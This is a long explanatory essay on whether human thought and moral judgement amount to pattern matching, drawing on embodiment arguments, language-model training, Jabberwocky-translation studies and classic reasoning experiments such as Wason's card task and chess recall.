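# Are human thought and morality pattern matching, and what do a body and a finite life add?

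## The question and the ideas behind it

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Ever since these systems began to answer questions and write essays, critics have objected that they only match patterns. Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic in June 2025 that the models write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Kelsey Piper quotes him in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, her attempt to rebut the objection in The Argument.

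When critics say that language models only match patterns, a common answer is that people do the same. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u", using the critics' term for a program that strings words together without understanding them. One response is that perhaps people do match patterns, but they also have bodies and die. The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* makes the point about bodies for a general audience, arguing that language is a tool for creatures whose bodies have to get things done. *Large Models of What?* (2024) adds the point about fragility, listing embodiment, participation and precariousness as features of human language that language models lack.

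In this exchange, pattern matching means responding to a new case based on its similarity to stored or learned cases. The similarity can be anything from a shared word to a shared abstract structure. The whole reply can be stated as five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion.

1. Human thought is pattern matching.
2. The patterns come from physical interaction with the world.
3. Moral judgement is more of the same: people class an act as wrong by its likeness to other acts they class as wrong.
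4. Moral concern, which is being moved by what happens to others for their own sake, comes from being vulnerable and mortal.
5. So a machine without a body or a death lacks understanding, or concern, or both.

It is hard to find one person who defends all of this at once, but the roboticist Pietro Morasso comes close. In *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* (2026), he describes human neural networks that learn through interaction with their surroundings from before birth. He traces people's ethical sensitivity to that bodily history, which he says includes awareness of personal limits and of life and death. He calls large AI models "disembodied and ethically agnostic". He offers this as a working hypothesis, and his remedy is to build robots that develop through bodily and social experience. So even Morasso leaves open the possibility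 that some machines could become ethically sensitive.

### How the premises come apart

The five premises sound as if each supported the next. In fact a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

If human thought is entirely pattern matching, that if anything strengthens the case that machines understand, since matching patterns is the one thing their critics agree they can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues this way in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, where he writes that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023) starts from a similar view of patterns but reaches the opposite conclusion, so agreement about patterns evidently settles very little about whether machines understand. It argues that a language model can produce good prose without understanding because much of meaning sits in common patterns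 of language use. It adds that written words are only a part of what people do with language, and that human speech also involves conscious experience.

The premise about bodies can hold even if thought mostly runs on rules. A child might learn what "heavy" means by lifting things and then work out by strict deduction which load will sink a raft. The premise also doesn't rule out machines, because it only says that people get their patterns from handling the world. Ruling out machines requires the stronger claim that the patterns can't be learned any other way, and the enormous stock of text produced by writers with bodies is an obvious candidate for another source.

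Moral judgement could work by comparison with known cases even if arithmetic and logic do not, so a philosopher could accept the third premise and reject the first. Or judgement might be deduction from principles, while concern still comes from vulnerability. Someone who believes that need not exclude machines either. *Mind the matter* quotes a proposal by Man and Damasio for robots whose bodies must stay within a narrow range of conditions to keep working, and whose design begins by "introducing vulnerability". Such a robot could be permanently damaged even if no one had settled whether it can die, so the two conditions that the fourth premise combines might have different effects.

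Finally, the conclusion might be true for reasons unrelated to the other four. For example, thought might require living tissue, or machines might lack concern because nobody wanted to build it in. The philosopher Paul Dumouchel holds roughly the second view. In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (2019), he says that an artificial system has no stake in the results of its own actions ("it is we who care about these"), and he attributes this to designers' choices. He argues that people want tools that do as they are told, and a machine with its own stake in the world might refuse.

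### Judging and caring, learning and having

Two distinctions do much of the work in what follows, and the five premises blur both.

One distinction is between moral judgement and moral concern. A football referee who sees a reckless tackle can rightly judge it to be wrong and feel nothing for the player on the ground. The player's mother can be distraught even if she can't tell from her seat in the stand whether anyone did anything wrong. Most people have both judgement and concern most of the time, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

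Writers on care ethics, an approach to morality that starts from relations of need and dependence, make a similar distinction. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* takes from Joan Tronto an account of attentiveness with two parts: noticing that someone needs something, and understanding the need as a claim on oneself. It contrasts this with Paro, a social robot that responds to touch and tone of voice and can calm people with dementia, but gives the same comfort to whoever is holding it. Paro may do this only because it is a simple robot, but the distinction would still apply to a much better one, since a system could recognise every need correctly and still not be moved by any of them.

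Dumouchel uses a similar but not identical distinction, Kant's contrast between acting morally and merely conforming to the moral law. His test is whether the agent could have acted otherwise, and a person could pass that test without caring about anyone.

The other distinction is between what is needed to learn an ability and what is needed to have it. Nearly everyone needs an instructor to learn to drive, but not to drive once they have learned. The same distinction applies to claims about bodies. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, separates the thesis that thinking requires having senses now from the thesis that it requires *having had* them at some time. Only the second allows for a being that loses its senses and goes on thinking the thoughts they made possible. He also separates causal grounding, where the senses bring a thought about, from constitutive grounding,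 where they are part of what the thought is.

Chalmers rejects both theses, at least as claims about every possible thinker. He grants that a human born with no working senses, including the sense of their own body, would very likely never come to think. But he treats this as a fact about how humans develop, which leaves open whether some other being could do arithmetic or philosophy without ever having sensed anything. He concedes that such a being would never fully grasp a concept like *red*. His argument rests on what seems conceivable, and he admits it is far from conclusive.

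The distinction between what a thinker needs now and what it needed in order to develop matters in ordinary argument too. Piper mocks the idea that intelligence requires a body one can move by pointing out that it would mean Stephen Hawking wasn't intelligent. The example counts against the claim that a thinker must be able to move about now, but not against the claim that a thinker must once have done so, because Hawking grew up walking and handling things like anybody else. The same question arises about concern for others. Perhaps only a creature that can be hurt would ever come to care about others, but it is not obvious that a mother who suddenly became invulnerable would stop caring about her children. The question is unusually practical for artificial networks, because engineers can copy a trained network, and the copy has the original's abilities without having gone through any training.

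### Where the dispute comes from

In *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854), George Boole wrote logic as a kind of algebra, so that one could reason by manipulating symbols under fixed rules. Symbolic AI applied this idea to computers. Its founders, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathan Rochester and Claude Shannon, proposed in 1955, as Dumouchel recounts, that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, places the field's public birth at a Dartmouth College conference the next year. A rival tradition, with roots in the 1940s, tried to imitate the brain's networks instead, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, present the two as opposed visions of what computers could be. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of the symbolic side, complained in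 *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that its adherents had to explain intelligent behaviour without appealing to the fact that people have bodies. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, he and his brother Stuart were only partly mollified. They argued that intelligence has to be motivated by purposes in the organism and by goals the organism picks up from a culture, and that networks had neither. They did not think AI was impossible, but according to a summary of *Mind Over Machine* (1986), a device with humanlike intelligence would need a body and an upbringing more or less like a human one. The language models that reached the general public in late 2022 could talk, though they had neither.

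### How a neural network learns

A neural network loosely resembles a brain. It consists of nodes, each holding a number, and connections between them, each with an adjustable weight that sets how strongly one node affects another. A node multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. It then usually passes the sum through a simple curve, because without this kind of step, many layers could compute only what a single layer could.

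Take a single node, without the curve, whose job is to flag junk mail. Its first input, *x*₁, is 1 if a message contains the word "prize" and 0 if not; its second, *x*₂, does the same for "meeting". The output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and it ought to be 1 for junk and 0 for everything else. Let the weights start at arbitrary values, 0.2 and 0.5. In comes a piece of junk with "prize" in it and no "meeting". The output is 0.2, so the error is 0.8. The training procedure then changes each weight by a fraction of the error times the input:

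new *w* = old *w* + *η* × error × *x*

With the learning rate, *η*, set to 0.5, the weight for "prize" rises to 0.6. The weight for "meeting" doesn't change, because its input was 0. The next message is a legitimate one about a meeting. The node outputs 0.5 when it should output 0, so the same formula lowers the weight for "meeting" to 0.25. After thousands of messages, the node flags junk fairly well, though no one has written a rule about prizes.

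Real networks have many layers, so it is hard to tell how much a connection deep inside contributed to an error in the output. Backpropagation, the standard solution, works backwards from the output and calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the error. *Nobel Prize in Physics spotlights key breakthroughs in AI revolution* credits Paul Werbos with applying it to neural networks in 1974, and Geoffrey Hinton and his co-workers with showing in the 1980s that it helps the middle layers pick out useful features by themselves, such as eyes in a picture. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave Hinton and John Hopfield the physics prize for their work on networks, contrasts this kind of training with having a machine follow predetermined instructions.

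### What a language model learns to do

A language model applies the same procedure to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In training, its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "three plus three is" is followed by "six", the penalty is about 0.69 when the network gave "six" a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 when it gave 0.9. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty over billions of words.

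After this first stage, a model continues text instead of answering questions. When Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old model that had gone through this stage only, it continued the sentence as if it were a passage from a history book, with invented facts. Developers then train the model to answer, first on instructions and then on human approval. For the approval step, according to Communications of the ACM, people score many answers, and a second network learns from those scores to predict how a person would rate an answer.

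One of Piper's readers objected that all of these models are still next-token predictors at every stage, and that the extra training merely shifts the predictions. This is right as a description of the output, since the finished model still produces its answer token by token from a set of probabilities. But those probabilities no longer estimate how a text on the internet would continue. Training has shifted them towards answers that people rate highly, so guessing the most likely next word is a poor description of what the finished system does.

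We may learn little about what goes on inside a system from the task that shaped it. This is the main point of Scott Alexander's version of "so do we", in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. According to a theory that neuroscientists call predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong. Alexander considers this a close but not exact analogue of predicting tokens. Evolution produced that learning process by selecting for survival and reproduction, yet people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about reproduction. He also cites work by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model represents the position in the line as a helix-like curve in six dimensions and compares quantities by rotating it, which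 is very different from looking up which word tends to follow another.

Alexander's main point would survive even if predictive coding turned out to be wrong about the brain, or only partly right, because it needs only the difference between what a training process rewards and what the resulting system does. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Deflating Deflationism* without relying on any theory of the brain. Someone who argues that a model "just predicts the next token", and therefore has no beliefs or reasoning, must show that explaining its behaviour as prediction rules out explaining it by beliefs and reasoning. Predicting the next token in "three plus three is", for example, is also doing a sum. Neuroscientists can likewise describe a person's behaviour in terms of cells, and few people conclude that the person has no beliefs. So the critic must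 either accept that the argument debunks human minds as well or say what makes the machine's case different.

This answers one bad argument against machine thought, but it doesn't show that machines think. Grzankowski and colleagues also allow an exception that matters for the moral half of the question. When a model produces a report of conscious experience, its training on many such human reports plausibly explains the words completely, so we don't need to assume an experience behind them. Similarly, a model that writes "I care what happens to you" has been trained on the words of many people who wrote such things and meant them. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the model cares, even if its judgement about what one ought to do is good.

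## What "pattern matching" means

Pattern matching can rely on many kinds of similarity between a new case and familiar ones, and some kinds take a far more capable system to detect than others.

### From lookup to abstraction

Lookup is the least demanding kind of pattern matching, because the new case has to be identical to a stored one. A child who has memorized the times tables can answer "seven eights" because she has stored that question with its answer. If the tables are all she knows, she can't answer "seventeen eights".

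Association links things that have often occurred together, so that "salt", for example, brings "pepper" to mind. This happens even in new sentences. But someone who had only the association wouldn't know whether pepper was a kind of salt, a substitute for it or just something often served with it.

A prototype is a typical instance, or the centre of a cluster of learned cases, that a matcher compares with new cases. *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children* gives the example of a category whose members tend to be small, round and shiny. No single feature determines whether something belongs. A large object that is round and shiny probably belongs, though less clearly than a small one, so membership comes in degrees.

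Analogy compares relations instead of features. A tadpole doesn't look much like a caterpillar, but it is to a frog roughly what a caterpillar is to a butterfly. A child who knows about caterpillars can use this similarity to guess what will happen to the tadpole.

Finally, a learner can acquire an abstraction, which is a pattern with gaps that new content can fill. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) takes its examples from the linguist Adele Goldberg. On her account, speakers learn many constructions. Some are fixed, like "kick the bucket", some have a gap, like "to jog ___ memory", and others have no fixed words at all, like the template behind "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "He baked her a muffin". Such templates explain how people can partly understand "the gostak distims the doshes", a sentence Andrew Ingraham made up over a century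 ago. Readers can tell that there is more than one dosh and that distimming is something a gostak does to them, though they have never seen any of the three words before.

### Odd and even

A number is even if its last digit is even. This rule classifies both 400 and 798 as even. Suppose a matcher without this rule scores a number by the share of its digits that are even, and classifies it as even if the score is above one half. It gives 400 a score of 3/3 and classifies it as even, but it gives 798 a score of 1/3, because only the 8 is even, and classifies it as odd.

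This illustrative matcher is crude because it gives every digit the same weight. A matcher trained on examples, like the junk-mail node described earlier, would learn to give the last digit more weight. It might end up with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the three digits.

| Number | Rule | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | even | 1.00 | 1.0 |
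| 798 | even | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 287 | odd | 0.67 | 0.2 |

The trained matcher gets all three numbers right, but it still scores 400 as "more even" than 798. With a little random noise in the scores, it would make more mistakes on 798 than on 400. If training continued until the weights were 0, 0 and 1, it would give the same answer as the rule for every three-digit number, and nobody could tell from its answers that it had ever made comparisons.

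People behave a little like the matcher in the last column. The number 798 comes from a real case in which a poll worker took it for odd and sent a voter to the wrong precinct. The psychologist Gary Lupyan then ran experiments on such mistakes. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), he reports that some educated adults class 798 as odd even though they can state the rule in full. A sizeable minority believe that 400 is more even than 798. According to Pacific Standard's *Artificial Intelligence Will Have to Figure Out Which Triangles Are the ‘Trianglest’*, there were 13 variations of the experiment, with 1,117 participants. To test other explanations of the errors, some variations added time pressure, and others spelled the numbers out or coloured individual digits. Most answers were correct. Lupyan thinks that people mentally represent 798 as closer to the odd numbers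 than 400 is, so that to them it is "almost odd" and doesn't just look odd.

So people can know a rule and still be influenced by similarity when they apply it. In Barncard (2013), *Even or odd*, Lupyan himself says that people can still follow rules, though not always perfectly, and adds that they have built computers that follow such rules without error. A reader of *the mind is not digital computer* (2013), a blog post about the study, objected that a program on an ordinary digital computer can also fail to learn a rule that seems obvious to us. Lupyan agreed that such failures don't settle how the brain computes. He said his larger aim was to stop researchers from assuming symbolic rules by default and to get them to ask how people manage to learn rules at all.

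### Reading nonsense

A language model probably doesn't answer only by looking up stored training text, though people often have something like this in mind when they call it a mere pattern matcher. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro points out that a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text takes up between 4 and 15 terabytes. The model is therefore 30 to 100 times too small to hold all of that text, though Gilestro accepts that models do memorise particular passages.

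In a more direct test, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas took English texts and replaced most or all of the content words, such as nouns and verbs, with random nonsense strings. They kept words like "the" and "if", and endings like "-ed". They then asked language models to translate these "Jabberwockified" texts, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, into normal English.

One sentence from an unpublished text became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Taken alone, it could mean that he ate a toasted bagel or bought a used book. But in the surrounding passage, also in nonsense, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down". If a zawk is something you pull up before sitting down, it is probably a chair. The model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair", and the original was "He dragged a second chair".

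One text the model got wrong was a post from an online forum about the Netherlands, asking whether *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch bacon, is safe to eat raw. The model turned it into a question about whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe to eat in the United States. It invented a Chinese grocery but kept the story, in which the writer and a partner go shopping, pick up something shelved among similar products, each try some at home, then read the label and search online without getting a clear answer. With a hint, the model moved the scene to a Dutch supermarket and the subject to sliced meat, but it chose *rookvlees*, smoked beef. In both versions, it recovered how the parts of the story were related and guessed the details.

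In a harder version, the word BLANK replaced every content word in a passage about a Massachusetts law on hearing aid labels. Google's Gemini 3 Pro restored most of the legal argument and named Massachusetts correctly, but it wrote about cigarette labels instead. The state can't be inferred from the passage's grammar, so the model must have drawn on something it had learned about American law, or perhaps on the original passage, if it had seen it in training.

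These results count heavily against lookup, since no database has an entry for "ghanc zawk". They also count against bare association, because the nonsense words had no history of occurring with anything. The January 2026 paper doesn't establish how reliably models can do this, since it mostly gives examples, with full results to follow. Some of those results have since appeared in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, for which Lupyan and Yang (2026) ran 150 passages through OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They measured how close each translation came to the original in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average was 0.59, against 0.43 when they compared the translations with other passages of the same genre. The difference is clear, but scores in the middle of the scale are hard to interpret, because they found that a translation with the right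 gist and wrong details can score about the same as one with the wrong gist and a few right details.

They also compared nine texts that the model had seen in training with nine unpublished student essays on matching topics. The familiar texts averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61. The difference was not statistically reliable, but a test with nine pairs could easily miss a real one. The model perfectly recovered only texts it had seen in training, such as the opening of *Great Expectations*, but it came close with one of the unpublished essays, which scored 0.92. So memory helps, sometimes a lot, but the model can also do the task without it. Models that have only learned to continue text can't do the task at all.

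People find these passages very hard, but Lupyan and Yang mention an experiment in which adults read a 600-word children's story once, with nonsense words replacing real ones. Afterwards, 38% correctly picked "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which stood for "cricket", while none of those who hadn't read the story did. That suggests a difference of degree, though the evidence is only one word in one story.

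In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow rules that go against the habits of ordinary text. They described invented languages with such rules to several models and gave no examples of correct output. A model that could only continue in familiar ways should have drifted back to ordinary English. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instructions, and for most rules most models did, though familiar phrasing still strongly influenced what they wrote. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that the models must be using some abstraction, not that this amounts to human understanding.

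### Too narrow or too wide

If "pattern matching" means lookup and association, it is false that human thought is pattern matching. People can add numbers they have never added before and understand sentences no one has ever uttered. The evidence above suggests the claim isn't even true of language models.

On the widest reading, where any learned abstraction counts as a pattern, the claim is true but excludes nothing. The matcher whose weights had become 0, 0 and 1 was in effect following the last-digit rule, and it would still count as matching patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that if patterns at every level of abstraction are allowed, pattern matching describes essentially everything in their paper. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas accept the wide reading and write that "it is patterns all the way down". They think people do mathematics with notations, diagrams and language, rather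 than by intuition alone, and that these tools let a pattern-matching mind handle larger and more abstract patterns. They may be right, but if working through a proof with pencil and paper counts as pattern matching, it is hard to think of an intellectual achievement that wouldn't. The claim then means little more than that people learn from experience and apply what they have learned, which is true of any learner.

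When critics say that language models only match patterns and others reply "so do we", the two sides may be using the phrase differently. The critic usually means something narrow, such as that the model recombines phrases without any grasp of what they are about. The person who replies needs a sense wide enough to cover algebra and friendship. Both can be sincere and right in their own sense, but the reply answers the critic only if they mean the same thing by "pattern matching".

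The word "just" makes the confusion worse. Saying that a model "just" matches patterns implies that it does nothing else worth mentioning, and usually that it lacks something in particular, such as abstraction, rules, or a connection between words and the world. Each of these claims would need different evidence. The Jabberwocky results, for example, bear on abstraction but don't show whether the model connects the word "chair" to actual chairs. A speaker who doesn't say what is missing mostly expresses a low opinion of the process. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas credit the statistician Cosma Shalizi with a contrast between two reactions to the same discovery, "just X?!" and "you can do that with X?!".

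Gilestro complains that many sceptics never say what is missing, or change their answer once a machine supplies it. He calls this the mimicry trap. A sceptic starts out convinced that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent. When it does something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, the sceptic calls it imitation, so no performance could ever count. Gilestro says doubters have treated animals the same way. When New Caledonian crows made hooked tools and used one tool to fetch another, doubters attributed it to instinct, then to conditioning, then to some narrower adaptation. He asks sceptics to name in advance a test that someone could run, that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and that would change their minds if a machine passed it.

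That is a fair request, but critics sometimes have good reason to change the test. People once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play excellent chess. When machines managed without it, the sensible conclusion was that chess had been a poor test. Gilestro allows for this and is suspicious only of repeated revisions. Showing that a sceptic keeps changing the test also doesn't prove that the machine understands anything. His demand for equal standards is more immediately useful when comparing models with people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models lag behind people in understanding simple sentences, and argues that the comparison overrated the people and underrated the models.

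Anyone who claims that people are pattern matchers should also be able to describe a finding that would prove the claim wrong.

### Three tests

To do so, they have to claim something between the two readings, namely that people's answers depend on how closely a new case resembles familiar ones, even where the resemblance ought not to matter. A rule, in contrast, is a procedure that works on the form of a problem whatever its content, so the answers of someone following one should not depend on resemblance in this way. The two ideas therefore predict different behaviour, which researchers can look for in both people and machines.

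One test is to look for content effects, which are changes in someone's answer caused by details irrelevant to the correct answer, such as the 7 and the 9 in 798. An experimenter keeps the form of a problem fixed and varies what it is about. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give computers as an example of systems with no content effects, since they work out "A or not B" without regard to what A and B mean. A content effect is good evidence that a person relies partly on similarity, but it doesn't show that they rely on it entirely, because they may apply a rule and get distracted. The absence of an effect is weaker evidence against similarity than it looks, because a matcher can give irrelevant details no weight, as the one with weights 0, 0 and 1 does.

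Another test is for role-filler independence, meaning that a relation such as "north of" is represented the same way whatever things it relates. Someone who learned the relation from cities should immediately be able to apply it to two pebbles on a map. The experimenter teaches a relation with some things and tests it with others. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* describes neural networks that failed a test like this. The networks had to identify relations, some of them arithmetic, between pictures in a row. They could recognise a trained arithmetic relation in new rows, but had great trouble when the same relation applied to a new attribute of the pictures. They had learned something more general than a list of examples but less general than the relation itself.

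The remaining test is for systematicity, the link between abilities that lets anyone who can think "John saw Mary" also think "Mary saw John". A fluent speaker who can say "the hotel is behind the station" can almost certainly say "the station is behind the hotel", but a tourist who memorised the first sentence from a phrasebook may have no idea how to say the second. Some philosophers argue that this link is explained by rules and structured representations in the mind, but one can test for it without accepting their explanation. The most useful test pairs have one member that is far more familiar than the other, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". A system that relies on familiar cases will tend to misread the second as the first, while one that represents who did what to whom separately from who usually does it should understand both equally well.

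## Evidence that people reason by matching patterns

In *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987), Howard Margolis, who taught public policy at the University of Chicago, argued that psychologists should explain rule-following as a form of pattern recognition, rather than the reverse. On his account, a person picks up a few cues from a situation, and these call up a pattern learned in earlier situations, along with a response. Margolis called this "jumping" because the person settles on an interpretation before taking in all the cues. He also thought people were poor judges of what had led them to a choice.

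He accepted that people can do logic. He pictured cognition as a ladder that begins with simple feedback, as when a moth flies towards a light, and ends with logic and mathematics. Pattern recognition is the second rung, and he thought the higher rungs had developed from the lower ones without radically new machinery.

Margolis applied the theory to a well-known error. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice as a student. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Margolis suggested that people take "likely" to mean "believable" and judge how well Linda fits each description, so they give a sensible answer to a different question. He proposed offering $10 for a correct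 choice to make people think about odds, but he gave no results.

Almost any wrong answer is the right answer to some other question, so it is too easy to explain errors as pattern matching after the fact. The theory makes a prediction only if it specifies beforehand which question people will answer instead of the one they were asked. The experiments below are better evidence where the researchers changed the cues and checked whether the answers changed too.

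### Four cards

In the psychologist Peter Wason's 1966 selection task, participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. Turning over the 4 is useless, since the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant on the other side. Usually fewer than one person in ten gets the answer right.

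In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers checking a bar for underage drinkers. The rule was now that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. The two versions match card for card:

| Letters and numbers | Drinkers in a bar | Could the other side break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| E | drinking beer | Yes |
| K | drinking cola | No |
| 4 | aged 25 | No |
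| 7 | aged 16 | Yes |

About three quarters of participants solved this version, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Almost everyone knows to check what the 16-year-old is drinking, though that card is logically equivalent to the 7, which most people leave alone.

This is a very large content effect, but the versions differ in more than content. Wason's participants had to find out whether a rule was true, while the police officers accepted the rule and looked for people breaking it. Some of the improvement may come from that change of task.

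A realistic setting isn't enough by itself, either. In 1972, British participants did well with a rule about the stamps needed on sealed and unsealed envelopes, at a time when unsealed letters cost less to send. Griggs and Cox could not reproduce that result with Americans, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*. One explanation is that the British remembered what happened when someone put too cheap a stamp on a sealed letter. But Psychology in Action concludes from the mixed results that people must be using knowledge more abstract than particular memories and more concrete than pure logic. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed something of this kind in 1985. They thought people have learned a general pattern for permissions, roughly "to do this, you must first meet that condition", and that the bar problem brings it to mind but the letters and numbers don't. People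 can apply such a pattern to cases they have never met, but it is still tied to a type of situation.

### Positions on a chessboard

If experts rely on stored patterns, they should lose most of their advantage when the patterns disappear. William Chase and Herbert Simon tested this in *Perception in Chess* (1973). A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. The master correctly placed around sixteen of about two dozen pieces at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the beginner. The master's advantage evidently came from seeing a real position as a handful of familiar groups, which Chase and Simon called chunks, such as a castled king behind its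 pawns, rather than from a better memory in general.

The study had only three players, and later work corrected some of its findings. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed newer experiments and found that stronger players usually keep a small advantage even with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance. In 1998 they also reported that masters use much larger chunks than the 1973 figures had suggested. To explain both findings, they proposed that masters store templates, which are outlines of common positions with gaps for the pieces that vary. So even in chess, some stored patterns fit more than one arrangement.

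The recall experiments show that stored patterns shape what experts see. But they test memory for positions, so they don't measure how much of choosing a move is recognition and how much is calculation. A master who sees at once that a king is exposed may still have to calculate, move by move, whether an attack works.

### Arithmetic in the market

Arithmetic should depend less on setting, since 7 times 8 is 56 whatever one is counting. In *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) compared 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also went to school, with 471 pupils who had never sold anything.

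Researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities so that the children selling to them couldn't rely on remembered totals. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. The child had to work out the two prices, 16 and 21 rupees, add them to get 37, and give change from a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the 201 children got the total right by their second try, mostly in their heads. Then the researchers introduced themselves and set school exercises. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on paper, and 54% could do two-digit subtraction. Reading the problems aloud didn't help, since only 3% solved a spoken division problem.

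The pupils had the opposite difficulty. In Delhi, 56% could do the written division, compared with 15% of the market children there. But in a pretend market with a time limit and no paper, only 10% of the pupils could give the correct change. Both groups also heard a story about a boy who takes 200 rupees to market and buys two vegetables, and had to work out how much he had left. On the first attempt, 36% of the market children and 1% of the pupils got it right.

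Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. Paying the children for correct answers made no detectable difference. Encouragement made the market children less stressed but no better at abstract subtraction. The researchers favor the explanation that a bare sum leads the market children to try school methods they have only half learned. This is close to what Margolis would expect, since in his account the look of a problem calls up a way of dealing with it.

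However, two of their findings are hard to explain by pattern matching alone. When the researchers set spoken problems with the same numbers, the market children solved 72% of those in a familiar context and 64% of those without one. Context made a difference, but a far smaller one than the gap between the market and the school test. The children's methods also used the structure of numbers. To multiply 11 by 43, for example, a child might take 10 times 43 and add another 43. When asked about goods from their own stalls, 44% described rounding or splitting up numbers like this at the usual prices, and 36% did so at new prices. The method works for any goods at any price, so the setting mainly affects whether a child thinks of using it.

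### Coffee and stew

Everyday causal reasoning is a harder case for the matching view, because people might be expected to rely on a structured world model, an inner representation of things and their causal relations that they can use to work out what would happen. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026; first issued in June and since revised) tested this with both people and language models. Lupyan is the psychologist whose participants mistook 798 for an odd number.

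The researchers recruited 162 people online in January 2025 and excluded 20 who failed attention checks or answered too quickly, leaving 142. Each participant read 55 short scenarios about someone called Ali and filled in a blank by choosing between two answers. There were 433 questions in 11 categories, such as heating, breaking, spilling and compass directions. Some were about the outcome of an event and others about its cause. The researchers also gave the same questions to 46 models, according to the appendix, though the number in the abstract is 25.

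People got 71% of the answers right, where guessing would give 50%. They could also fail at one version of a problem and succeed at another that needed the same knowledge, as with these questions about soup:

| Situation | What people filled in | Right answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove, and Ali turns the stove on | What happens to the soup | It gets warmer | 85% |
| The soup is on the table, and Ali turns the stove on | What happens to the soup | It gets colder | 31% |
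| Ali turns the stove on, and the soup gets colder | Where the soup is | On the table | 95% |

The last row shows that nearly everyone knows a stove won't heat soup that isn't on it, but most didn't use that knowledge when predicting the outcome.

In a follow-up, Studdiford and Lupyan kept six scenarios fixed and changed only the object, with 16 objects in each. When coffee stood on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% correctly said the coffee would get colder. With stew in place of coffee, fewer than 1% gave the correct answer. For rice, the answers were close to chance. People were also about twice as likely to say the table got wet when Ali knocked over an empty teapot as when he knocked over an empty jar.

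The kinds of question that were hard for people were also hard for the models. Across the 11 categories, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.84 with human accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match. The agreement was weaker for individual questions, where the model's results explained 28% of the variation in people's. On the follow-up questions, where only the object changed, a newer Gemma model's results had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's.

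To check whether people had merely been guessing, Studdiford and Lupyan tested another group of either 49 or 70 people (the paper gives both numbers) and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People were 3.84 times as likely to get a question wrong the second time if they had got it wrong the first time, which is enough to rule out pure guessing. Studdiford and Lupyan describe the consistency as moderate and say that it varied between categories.

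Some of the "errors" are debatable, though. According to the answer key, a glass standing on a table breaks when Ali bumps the table, although most glasses survive this. The stew question is debatable too. In a story of three short sentences, a reader naturally assumes that the stove is there for a reason, most obviously that Ali is about to heat the stew. People reheat stew on a stove more often than they do coffee. If participants filled in the story this way, they used relevant knowledge to answer a slightly different question, as Margolis said of Linda. This explanation works less well for the empty teapot, and not at all for compass directions. If a painting is east of Ali and he turns around, it is still east of him, but only 31% of participants said so.

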